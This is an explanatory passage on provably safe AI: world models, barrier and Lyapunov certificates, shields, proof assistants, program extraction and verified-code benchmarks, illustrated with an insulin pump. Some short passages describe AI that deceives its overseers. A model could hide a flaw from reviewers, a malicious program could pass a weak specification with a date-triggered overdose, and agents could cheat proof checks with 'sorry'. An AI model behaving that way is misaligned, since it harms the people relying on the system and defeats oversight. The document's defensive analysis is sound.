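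This reply meets the demand for precision, but somebody still has to show that the model is sound. Nobody can prove from physics that a unit of insulin never lowers a given patient's glucose by more than 50 mg/dL. The range comes from data, and alcohol or illness may push the patient outside it. To be more certain, a designer has to widen the ranges, which makes the guarantee less useful. If a unit might lower glucose by 100 and the sensor might be off by 40, the largest dose that can be guaranteed safe is 0.7 units. For some problems, a model with ranges wide enough to be sound may not allow any useful action.

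Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, it should also be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. This does not seem to follow, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. A system might also predict the world well with a model that no human could audit.

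Their other reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. If no model is good enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can establish that it does. This is a good answer to anyone who believes that testing avoids the problem, but it does not show that a good enough model exists.

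AI may make the work easier. Language models can already write programs that describe parts of the world, and they could suggest missing cases for people to check. Progress in automated theorem proving helps the verifier most, and helps much less with measuring how a particular patient responds to insulin, because that requires data from the patient.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because anyone who doubted that the AI was safe must now believe that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. He would rather people analysed threats directly, by asking what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. He still wants formal verification to be part of a varied set of methods.

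Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should be allowed to make a sequence only with a proof that it is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Omohundro answers that the idea was narrower. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make anything else. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly describe machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This specification is far more practical because it concerns the machine and not the human body. But it also illustrates Hatfield-Dodds's point, because the board must now answer the hard biological question of which sequences are safe, and its answer becomes part of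 the trusted base.

Other supporters want to overapproximate some of the biology as well. A virus has to enter human cells to infect them, so a checker could reject any sequence that encodes a protein that might help a virus enter. The checker would not need to predict how an illness develops. However, it would also reject some useful gene therapies and would not cover poisons, and biologists cannot build it today.

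Moving a difficulty can still be worthwhile if it makes assumptions explicit. A physician can dispute a statement such as "one unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL", a regulator can ask about it and a monitor can test it, but nobody can do this with an assumption implicit in a network's training data. Dalrymple and colleagues add that specifications and verification methods are reusable, so checking each new system should take less work, whereas developers have to repeat thorough tests for every model. Explicit assumptions could also help rivals that distrust each other verify compliance with an agreement, as inspections do for nuclear treaties.

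Hatfield-Dodds is not persuaded. He approves of run-time monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That part of his criticism seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. His criticism does suggest that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name, because many people will take it to mean that nothing can go wrong.

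His doubts about feasibility are harder to answer. He does not believe that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful, or specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. He also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend the approach's feasibility, but about AI in general when they explain its importance. Supporters say that the research is young and that AI assistance will speed up the slow work of modelling. The British government's Safeguarded AI programme helps fund the research.

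Hatfield-Dodds also objects that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools, and that proofs which treat their floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. This objection has less force against a gatekeeper, which checks only the proposed action and the proof and doesn't need to analyse the network. But the network has to find actions that come with proofs, which may make it slower or less capable than a competitor that acts without them.

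### Human psychology and harm

The pump's world model can list everything the patient might do because the list is short. The patient may or may not eat, and may or may not go for a walk. A chatbot's user might do almost anything after reading a reply. If the world model allows every reaction, every reply has a possible future in which the user misunderstands it and gets hurt, so the verifier rejects every reply. For the verifier to approve any reply, the designer has to rule out some reactions, which requires a theory of human psychology that nobody has. A capable system might also manipulate people in ways its designers had not thought of.

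The specification is just as hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with a definition of harm based on a causal model. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each context has a default utility, the level people would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one.

Suppose the default utility of a pump wearer's day is 0.8. A dose of 6.5 units puts the patient in hospital, with a utility of 0.3, whereas 1.9 units would have led to 0.7. The larger dose caused harm, even though the smaller one would also have left the patient below the default. If the patient was instead in hospital with appendicitis, and every possible dose would have led to 0.3, no dose caused harm.

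The definition is precise, but it depends on the default. A day of high glucose with a utility of 0.7 can count as harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6. People may disagree about the right default, especially when judging whether a piece of advice harmed someone. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it would be a challenge, "to put it mildly", to apply the definition in a complex world model.

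Safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. For example, it is hard to define formally what a car's camera software should recognise as a pedestrian, but fairly easy to define a collision. This helps when the harm is physical, but not much with a chatbot, where the harm may be a false belief or a bad decision.

Some supporters concede this point and consider the approach a poor fit for chatbots and for anything that depends on what particular individuals will do. They recommend it for systems that engineers understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and above all for software, where secure infrastructure would limit the damage any human or AI attacker could do. Many separate applications might together provide broad coverage.

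This narrower version faces an objection from economics. According to Hatfield-Dodds, a world that relied only on limited AI tools would not be stable, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and passing the answer to a robot. Explicit software is also unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Omohundro proposes putting gatekeepers on infrastructure such as laboratories, chips and power stations to block any action that lacks a proof. Even a very capable AI system would then be unable to misuse that infrastructure. However, a gatekeeper stops only the actions that go through it, so this plan requires gatekeepers on nearly everything dangerous, including equipment already in use.

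### What is still in dispute

Both sides agree that a proof is conditional on its world model, and that formal verification should be one method among several. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the different methods as a portfolio, and expect simple tools, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, to be useful even if their more ambitious plans fail. The two sides disagree about how far useful sound models extend beyond software and simple machines, and whether those models can be built before the AI systems that would need them.

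Goldhaber and Omohundro have proposed testing the physical side of this on a small scale by building a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock has few moving parts and its world model doesn't need to include psychology, but somebody has to define "pick" broadly enough to cover methods that no locksmith has thought of. Hatfield-Dodds likes the proposal but offered to bet against it, and Goldhaber accepted the main terms. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three consistent copies by the end of 2026. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock.

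## Certificates and shields for learned controllers

An insulin pump can use a controller found by gradient search and still have a proof about the patient's glucose. The proof covers the loop that the controller forms with the body, and it requires a world model and a state, which is a list of numbers describing the situation. Simulating the loop covers only a finite time. A certificate assigns a number to every state so that checking one step from each state establishes what can happen over any number of steps. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) divides such a proof into a proof rule, which turns the specification into conditions on a function, and a certificate, which is a function that meets them.

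### Invariant sets and barrier functions

A set of states is invariant if the system can never leave it once inside. Suppose x is the distance of glucose from a target of 120 mg/dL, in hundreds of mg/dL. Each hour the pump halves this distance, while meals and activity add a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction:

x′ = 0.5x + w,

where x′ is the value an hour later. If |x| is at most 0.2, then |x′| is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. Glucose that starts between 100 and 140 mg/dL therefore stays there forever in this model, whatever order the disturbances come in. The smaller set with |x| at most 0.15 is not invariant, because 0.15 can lead to 0.175.

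The set of safe states is seldom invariant. A patient at 90 mg/dL with a full unit of insulin still acting is above 70 now but may soon be at 40, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. An invariant set has to exclude such states, so the state must include the amount of active insulin.

A barrier function B describes a suitable set. It is zero or negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step can take it from zero or below to a positive value. The states where B is at most zero then form an invariant set with no unsafe states in it. For the pump, let G be glucose and I the units of insulin still acting, and suppose that each unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL and nothing else lowers it. One barrier function is

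B = 70 + 50I − G.

As the active insulin takes effect, 50I falls at least as much as G does, so B does not rise. Food raises G, which lowers B. Only a new dose can raise B, by 50 for each unit. So any controller that starts with B at zero or below and never gives a dose larger than −B/50 units keeps glucose at 70 or above forever. At 150 mg/dL with one unit still active, B is −30 and the largest allowed dose is 0.6 units.

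### Lyapunov functions and supermartingales

Unlike barrier functions, which certify safety, Lyapunov functions certify stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Without the disturbance, the example above becomes x′ = 0.5x, and V = x² falls by three quarters at each step. With the disturbance, the system may not settle at zero, but |x| still shrinks whenever it is above 0.2. Starting from 1, |x| is at most 0.6 after one step, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25.

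If disturbances are random and occasionally large, there may be no useful invariant set. The certificate can then be a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. If V is a supermartingale that starts at V₀ and cannot be negative, then

P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V₀/λ.

Suppose a quantity starts at 0.01 and at each step either doubles or drops to zero, with equal chance. Its expected next value equals its present value, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 1 per cent. If each run stops once it reaches 1, the average over all runs stays at 0.01, but it would be higher if more than 1 per cent of them had stopped at 1 or above. The exact chance is 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent, because the quantity needs seven doublings in a row.

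*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses this inequality to prove that a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. V is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p), V must fall by at least a fixed amount per step on average. For p = 0.99 that level is 100, and the chance that V reaches it before the system reaches the target is at most 1 per cent. All other runs reach the target safely, because V cannot be negative and so cannot keep falling forever. For the pump, the target might be a glucose level between 100 and 140 after a high reading of 250.

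This guarantee has no time limit. A similar certificate can show that a system stays safe forever with high probability, but no such certificate exists if every day brings some fixed chance of a low, however small. A low is then certain to happen eventually, so the designer has to limit the claim to a period such as a year.

### Training a certificate against a checker

Engineers traditionally built Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the system's physical energy. A neural network can represent the function instead, and counterexample-guided synthesis is one way to train it.

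1. A learner uses gradient search to find a network that meets the conditions at a finite sample of states.
2. A checker searches the whole region for a state that violates them.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to the sample and trains again.
4. If it proves that none exists, the network is a certificate.

The checker may be a network verifier or an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a given set of formulas.

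Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* on a system in which x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y. They wanted V to fall everywhere within a distance of 100 from the origin. The simple choice x² + y² fails because it rises at a rate of 192 at x = 10 and y = 2, so a checker could return that point. Giving y more weight, as in x² + 2,500y², makes V fall throughout the circle. The loop in the experiment needed two counterexamples and succeeded in its third round, with a network of two hidden neurons. On four systems with two or three variables, the method took between 0.3 and 33 seconds. It may run forever without finding a certificate, and it ran out of time with some larger networks and regions.

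The system may leave the circle even when V falls everywhere inside it. From x = 90 and y = 40, x grows quickly and carries the system outside, where nobody has checked V. The guarantee covers only states where V is below its lowest value on the circle's edge, which is 10,000 for V = x² + 2,500y². These states form a thin ellipse, called a certified region of attraction, with 2 per cent of the circle's area. For systems that move in discrete steps, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also accounts for every state that a single step could reach.

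Abate and colleagues train only the certificate, for systems whose behaviour is fixed. Žikelić and colleagues train a controller along with it, and both networks can change after a counterexample. Their checker tests the states on a grid and requires V to fall by an extra margin there. A margin of τK covers the states in between if every state is within τ of a grid point and the fall in V shrinks by at most K per unit of distance from that point.

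The table shows the highest probabilities proved on three simulated tasks within a three-hour time limit. The last two columns show the results when starting from a controller with a fifth as much initial training.

| Task | Controller and certificate trained together | Less initial training, controller fixed | Less initial training, both trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable linear system | 93.3% | None | 96.7% |
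| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | None | None |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | None | 80.9% |

The search found no certificate for any of the three poor controllers as they stood, but it succeeded for two of them when it could also change the controller. The linear system did better from the worse starting point, which suggests that the figures depend partly on luck in the search. The controllers may be safer than the proofs show, but an insulin pump with a proven 90 per cent probability of staying safe could still cause low blood sugar in one run out of ten.

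Researchers often test newer methods on a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables, for position, tilt and their rates of change. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), finding a controller and a certificate for it took about a day. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, cut the time for the final check to 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the previous best method, and certified a region 16 times as large. (In six dimensions, a region that is 1.6 times as wide in every direction has about 16 times the volume.)

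In a harder version, the drone has to estimate its state from six distance readings. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) gave the first formal certificate for a neural controller in this setting, which took 8.9 hours to check. Shi and colleagues certified a region 164 times as large in 0.8 hours. They used certified training and split the state space more finely wherever the verifier's bounds were too loose. Training on counterexamples alone usually removes the violations that a search can find, but the resulting network is slow to verify.

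Checking the certificates remains the main difficulty. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval bounds are often too loose to prove anything on large regions and that SMT solvers scale poorly. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the SMT solver with linear bounds and handles much larger networks. But the physical systems are still small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a proof for a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system with three variables.

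### Certificates for digital circuits

Learned certificates are especially useful when the world model is exact, as it is for a digital circuit, whose design determines every possible next state. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses them to prove that circuits meet specifications about behaviour over unlimited time. One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills with seven packets and empties again. Its specification requires, among other things, that it always become full again. The certificate for this requirement is a ranking function, a number that falls at every clock cycle until the buffer is full. It is 8 when the buffer is empty and about to fill, then 7, 6 and so on. Since it cannot fall forever, the buffer must eventually fill.

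Giacobbe and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons on random runs of each circuit, and an SMT solver then checked every possible step. With a limit of five hours per task, the method solved 180 of 194 tasks, while the best commercial tool solved 156 and the best academic tool solved 117. Training usually took less than five minutes, and the check took longer than the training on 97 per cent of the tasks. The tasks came from only ten designs. The method solved none of the ten tasks for one design, a video controller, because the gradient search got stuck.

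The same method could help verify a pump's electronics, but none of these circuits was a learned controller. The result still shows that a small network can be a practical way to find a proof, even where specialised tools have been developed for decades.

### Shields

The barrier function for the pump works for any controller that never gives more than −B/50 units. One option is to prove that the network stays within this limit in every state. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) takes this approach, using a network verifier to prove the property of the network and a theorem prover to derive the safety of the whole system from it. The alternative is to leave the network unverified and enforce the limit with a shield.

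*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield by solving a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the environment picks any event that a coarse world model allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the system ever becomes unsafe. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states and removes every state from which the environment can force a loss. The controller can stay within the remaining states forever, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep it there.

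Their example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds at the highest inflow could fill the tank. The game has 602 states, and its size does not depend on the size of the controller's network.

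A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it. Both kinds also work during training, so the controller can learn without violating the specification. A shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training, because the controller may still choose unsafe ones.

For the pump, the barrier function gives the shield directly. If the sensor may read up to 15 mg/dL too high, the largest permitted dose is

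(reading − 15 − 70)/50 − I.

If the reading is 160, half a unit is still acting, and the network outputs a dose of 2 units, the formula gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the shield delivers 1 unit. It would leave any dose below 1 unit unchanged. A fixed rule that blocks insulin only when the reading is below 90 would allow the full 2 units, and true glucose could fall from 145 to 20.

Kwon and colleagues found that a shield with fixed rules often made simulated glucose control worse than no shield. Large doses to correct high glucose caused lows, the shield then recommended food, and glucose swung up and down. A shield that forecast glucose did better in most settings. The exceptions included a controller so poor that adjusting its choices helped little, and fixed rules sometimes worked better with it.

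The barrier-based shield prevents only low glucose, which a pump that never delivers insulin would also do. A useful specification also limits high glucose, but the game may then have no safe states. If a patient may eat 100 grams of carbohydrate without warning and insulin acts slowly, perhaps no pump can keep glucose between 70 and 250. In that case, the designer would at least learn from computing the shield that the specification is impossible in the model, before anyone wears the pump.

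### What has to be right

The trusted base consists of the checker, the world model, the sensors and, for a shield, the code and hardware that enforce its decisions, and excludes the training.

The world model is the weakest of these for a pump. Suppose a unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 50. At 170 mg/dL with two units acting, B is zero, so the state is inside the supposedly safe set, but glucose can fall to 50. A manual injection has a similar effect, because the pump's record of active insulin is then too low. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins automatically if the environment does something the model excludes, so their proof guarantees nothing after such an event.

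Designers can allow for some error in a learned model. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, measure the model's largest error on a grid and add an allowance for the gaps. If the largest error is 0.01, the diagonal of a grid cell is 0.01, and the real and learned systems each change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the total is

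0.01 + ½ × (2 + 2) × 0.01 = 0.03.

The certificate must then hold with a margin large enough to absorb an error of 0.03. No certificate can have such a margin at the equilibrium, where V is zero, so a small region around it needs separate treatment. The limit of 2 for the real system has to come from knowledge of the physics, and for a human body it would be one more assumption.

Some shields also lack a proof of safety within their own model. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) builds its shield from simulations because exact computation is too hard for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches. The resulting controllers do well in statistical tests, but the shield has no general guarantee.

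### Many variables, and conversation

The computation needed for checking can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables, a million for three and a trillion for six. Shi and colleagues avoid much of this work by splitting only the difficult regions, but a detailed model of the body could have far more than six variables.

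If a large system consists of many loosely connected parts, each part can have its own certificate. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) does this with one Lyapunov function per part. Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to lines of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids, where a disturbance must not grow as it passes from one part to the next. For a line of cars, the condition might be

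next Vᵢ ≤ 0.5Vᵢ + 0.4Vᵢ₋₁,

where Vᵢ measures how far car i is from its proper speed and spacing, and car i − 1 is the one in front. The weights add up to 0.9, so without new disturbances the largest V in the line falls by at least 10 per cent per step, however many cars there are. If the weights added up to 1.1, the bound would allow growth by a factor of 6.7 over 20 steps. Each check involves only a car and its neighbour, and identical cars can share one certificate. Barrier functions can also combine in this way. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which the sum of local functions is a barrier certificate for the whole system.

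Splitting a system into parts helps less when each part strongly affects all the others, as glucose, insulin, stress and exercise may in the body.

A conversation with a language model is a much harder case. Without a theory of how readers react to a reply, nobody can list the variables that make up the state. Most of the checks in this section also rely on nearby states behaving alike, so that one calculation can cover a small region. Text lacks this property, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

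Shields can still limit some of what a language model does. For example, if a model can make payments from an account, a shield can block any payment that would overdraw it. A proof that the shield works is possible because the balance and pending payments form a small state that changes in a known way. The proof would not cover what the model tells people about their money.

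## Replacing the network with a program that can be proved correct

Shields and certificates leave the learned controller in place. The alternative is to use a network only for learning and then run an ordinary program instead. A pump's designer would train a network on patient data, work out the dosing rule it had learned, write that rule as code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Patients' pumps would run only this code.

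### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose this for the most powerful AI systems. Their plan has three steps.

1. AI systems discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these into proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.
3. A worldwide standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only code with such a proof.

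People would write the specification, with help from AI. An AI system could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

The plan relies on the claim that neural networks work so well because gradient search can train them. A search through all possible Python programs has no slopes to follow. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a trained network is just one way of doing a lot of arithmetic in parallel, and that conventional code that does the same job should be about as fast. This is plausible wherever such code exists, but their argument does not show that it exists for everything a network can learn.

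They also argue that no other path is safe. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it. A capable enough adversary may find that sequence. But a property's proof can be far too long to write down, such as a list of all 10³¹ combinations of a pump's last 12 sensor readings, so failing to find a proof does not show that a system is unsafe.

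Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI system may need roughly human-level general intelligence to turn much of its own know-how into code, because humans are the only species that can do so. In that case the method would become available only after the systems it was meant to make safe had been built.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. It checks every step of each proof. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. Here is a dose limiter in Lean, with doses in tenths of a unit.

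```
def limit (d : Nat) : Nat := min d 100

theorem limit_safe (d : Nat) : limit d ≤ 100 :=
  Nat.min_le_right d 100
```

The first line defines a function that takes a whole number d and returns the smaller of d and 100. The second line is the specification, which requires the result to be at most 100 (10 units of insulin) for every d. The last line is the proof, which uses a theorem from Lean's library that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than the second. If somebody changed the 100 in the definition to 1,000, Lean would reject the proof.

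Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects proofs. Most of a proof assistant consists of tools that help people find proofs, and bugs in these tools do no harm because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The kernel also checks proofs written by an AI system, even one that is trying to deceive its users. The trusted base therefore includes the kernel and the specification, but not the author of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for Metamath, another formal language, that is only 300 lines of Python.

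Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. Intermediate goals greatly reduce the search. If each step of a 40-step proof offers two choices, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. If somebody can state what should be true halfway, the search splits into two 20-step searches with about a million candidates each.

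Dafny and Verus are programming languages that automate more of this work. The programmer states what each function requires and ensures, and an SMT solver tries to find the proof. The programmer may have to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. This is usually less work than writing a proof in Lean, but the trusted base includes the solver, which is much larger than Lean's kernel.

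### What people have verified by hand

The best-known precedent is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as specified. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code. It took around 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the microkernel took about two person-years. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

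DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested such software against attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Nora Ammann, who directs a British programme on verified AI, writes in its programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), that verified components such as seL4 held up under sustained attack by red teams on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. In one test, the attackers began with control of a less critical part of the helicopter's software but could not reach the flight controls.

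That test also shows why verifying a small component can be so useful. seL4 keeps programs apart, so a fault in one need not spread to the others. If a pump ran on a verified microkernel, a hacker who took over its unverified phone connection still could not reach the motor unless the design allowed it.

Software that has been proved correct is rare mainly because the proofs take so much effort. Ammann notes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. Even if it grew only in proportion to size, an operating system with 100 million lines of code would take about 230,000 person-years. Proposals to verify AI systems in this way therefore depend on AI to do most of the work.

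### Extracting a program from a trained network

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automatically converts small networks into Python programs. The networks are recurrent, which means they read a list one item at a time and store their memory as a set of numbers called the hidden state.

1. MIPS trains networks of increasing size until one makes no mistakes in testing, then looks for the smallest that still makes none.
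2. It simplifies the network by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which leaves the outputs as they were.
3. It looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden state. If the values of one hidden number are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It tabulates how each state and input lead to the next state and output, finds a short formula that fits the table, and writes the formula as Python.

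The second step, simplification, makes the extracted program much easier to read. For example, one network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. The program that MIPS first extracted from it has five interacting variables and unexplained constants such as 483 and 190. The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

Another network learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS interprets as two bits. The extracted program goes through the two numbers digit by digit, from right to left. At each step it looks at three bits, which are the two digits and the carried bit. It outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and it carries a 1 if at least two are. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), it outputs 0 and carries 1 twice, then outputs 1, which gives 100, or 4. The network learned this method, which children also learn for ordinary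 addition, without being programmed to use it.

Michaud and colleagues then proved by hand in Dafny that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers that never occurred in training or testing. The proof is only about the program, so it would be valid even if the extraction had misrepresented the network. A bad extraction would produce either a program that cannot be proved correct or a different program that also meets the specification.

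MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given example inputs and outputs and three attempts at each task, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and there were 19 that neither solved. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether a method that learns nothing from human code could solve problems that a language model couldn't, not to show that MIPS was better. The comparison is now out of date, because language models have improved a great deal since January 2024.

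The score also comes from an easy selection of tasks, because the benchmark left out every task that the networks had failed to learn perfectly. MIPS failed on tasks such as finding the largest number so far and finding the more common of two digits. Some networks were too noisy, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Others stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent. A dosing network would probably do the same, since glucose and active insulin vary continuously.

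MIPS would scale poorly to larger networks even without noise, because it tries every way of matching clusters to bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

### Generating code and proof together

A more direct route is to give a language model the specification and ask for the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and accept what the model writes. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verification tool for Rust). One of them, for the same binary addition that MIPS extracted, requires that every digit of the result be 0 or 1 and that the number the result represents equal the sum of the numbers the inputs represent.

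The model fills in the blanks for the code and the proof. A script then looks for known ways of cheating, such as the Lean command "sorry", which leaves a proof unfinished, and the language's own checker examines the rest. If the checker finds an error, the model gets the error message and tries again, with five attempts allowed for most tasks. The table shows the results for nine models.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
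|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny is the easiest because the solver does much of the proof and integers have no size limit. In Verus, the proof must also rule out errors such as integer overflow. Models usually wrote the program without difficulty and then failed to prove it correct.

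These figures understate what models can do now. On an easier task, adding the missing hints to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent for a single model in 2025. The change was larger on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, of which Bursuc and colleagues' nine models together solved 8 per cent. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested AI agents on the same set, letting them run Lean and search its library as they worked. The best agent produced a program with a complete proof for 92 per cent of the problems whose specifications were sound. Part of this gain comes from the tools, and part from leaving out faulty specifications.

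The models still fail on many harder problems. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests models on 77 classical algorithms, with the same requirements in all three languages. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43 per cent in Dafny and 12 per cent in each of the other two. The models did fairly well on sorting and basic data structures and badly on graph algorithms. *SeVerus* (2026) reports that the best agent in an earlier study completed more than 80 per cent of 849 proofs from real Verus projects, but points out that the agent received the relevant lemmas and didn't have to find them in the project.

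*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test so far. Its 43 tasks are whole projects with several modules each, adapted from real software such as blockchain protocols and distributed systems, and they contain 2,705 specifications in total. To solve a project, an agent must write every function and prove every specification, because any unproven specification leaves room for the bug it would have caught. The strongest agent solved 27 projects, and 10 were not solved by any agent.

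On the unsolved projects, the agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of first proving general lemmas that many proofs could share. Being free to choose the implementation helped on easier projects, because an agent could write a simpler algorithm that was easier to prove correct, but on harder projects agents often rewrote a function and broke proofs elsewhere.

Such agents might be able to handle a pump's dosing code, because it is much smaller than most of these projects. But a proof about the patient's glucose would still need a model of the body.

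### Building a system from readable parts

Segerie and Gédéon propose keeping the readable code without requiring a proof that it is correct. In their plan, called constructability, a language model writes an AI system as ordinary code and improves it in small steps. People and other models review each proposed change, or pull request, before it becomes part of the system. Where plain code is too hard to write, the system may include small networks for narrow tasks.

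They argue that readable code would reveal problems that are hard to see in a large network. The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right, for example, would be a rule that a reviewer could read and correct. They also agree with the objection that a proof needs a very accurate world model, and they expect writing legible code to be orders of magnitude easier than proving it correct.

Their main evidence that such systems can be powerful comes from hand-written programs. Between versions 1 and 10, the chess program Stockfish rose from a rating of 2,748 to 3,528, well above any human's, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which made it stronger still, so the example is also evidence for neural networks.

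Segerie and Gédéon built a prototype that recognises flowers in photographs. Separate small networks detect petals, the central disk, leaves and stems, and further networks combine their outputs. The parts were partly interchangeable, since accuracy did not noticeably fall when they replaced the petal detector with one trained separately on slightly different images. But the system scored only 76 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent and an ordinary network of about 1,000 parameters scored 92 per cent. They also had to sort the training images by hand, because the language models they tried were too unreliable.

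Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that the plan is speculative and call their reasoning "armchair". They think it depends mainly on whether a modular system of readable parts can match networks in which everything connects to everything. They are less confident that the plan is safe than that it is feasible. A model good enough to write such code would itself be a large network whose safety nobody can guarantee, so it would have to stay confined to a laboratory, and all the leading developers would have to agree not to release theirs. A reviewer could also miss a flaw that a capable model had hidden on purpose. Segerie and Gédéon assume that such deception is not a serious problem.

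A proof protects against that kind of deception only if the specification forbids the harmful behavior. Suppose a pump's specification limits each dose to 10 units. A malicious program could deliver 10 units every hour on one day next year and still have a valid proof. A person who read the code might notice the date, so readable code and proofs can complement each other.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

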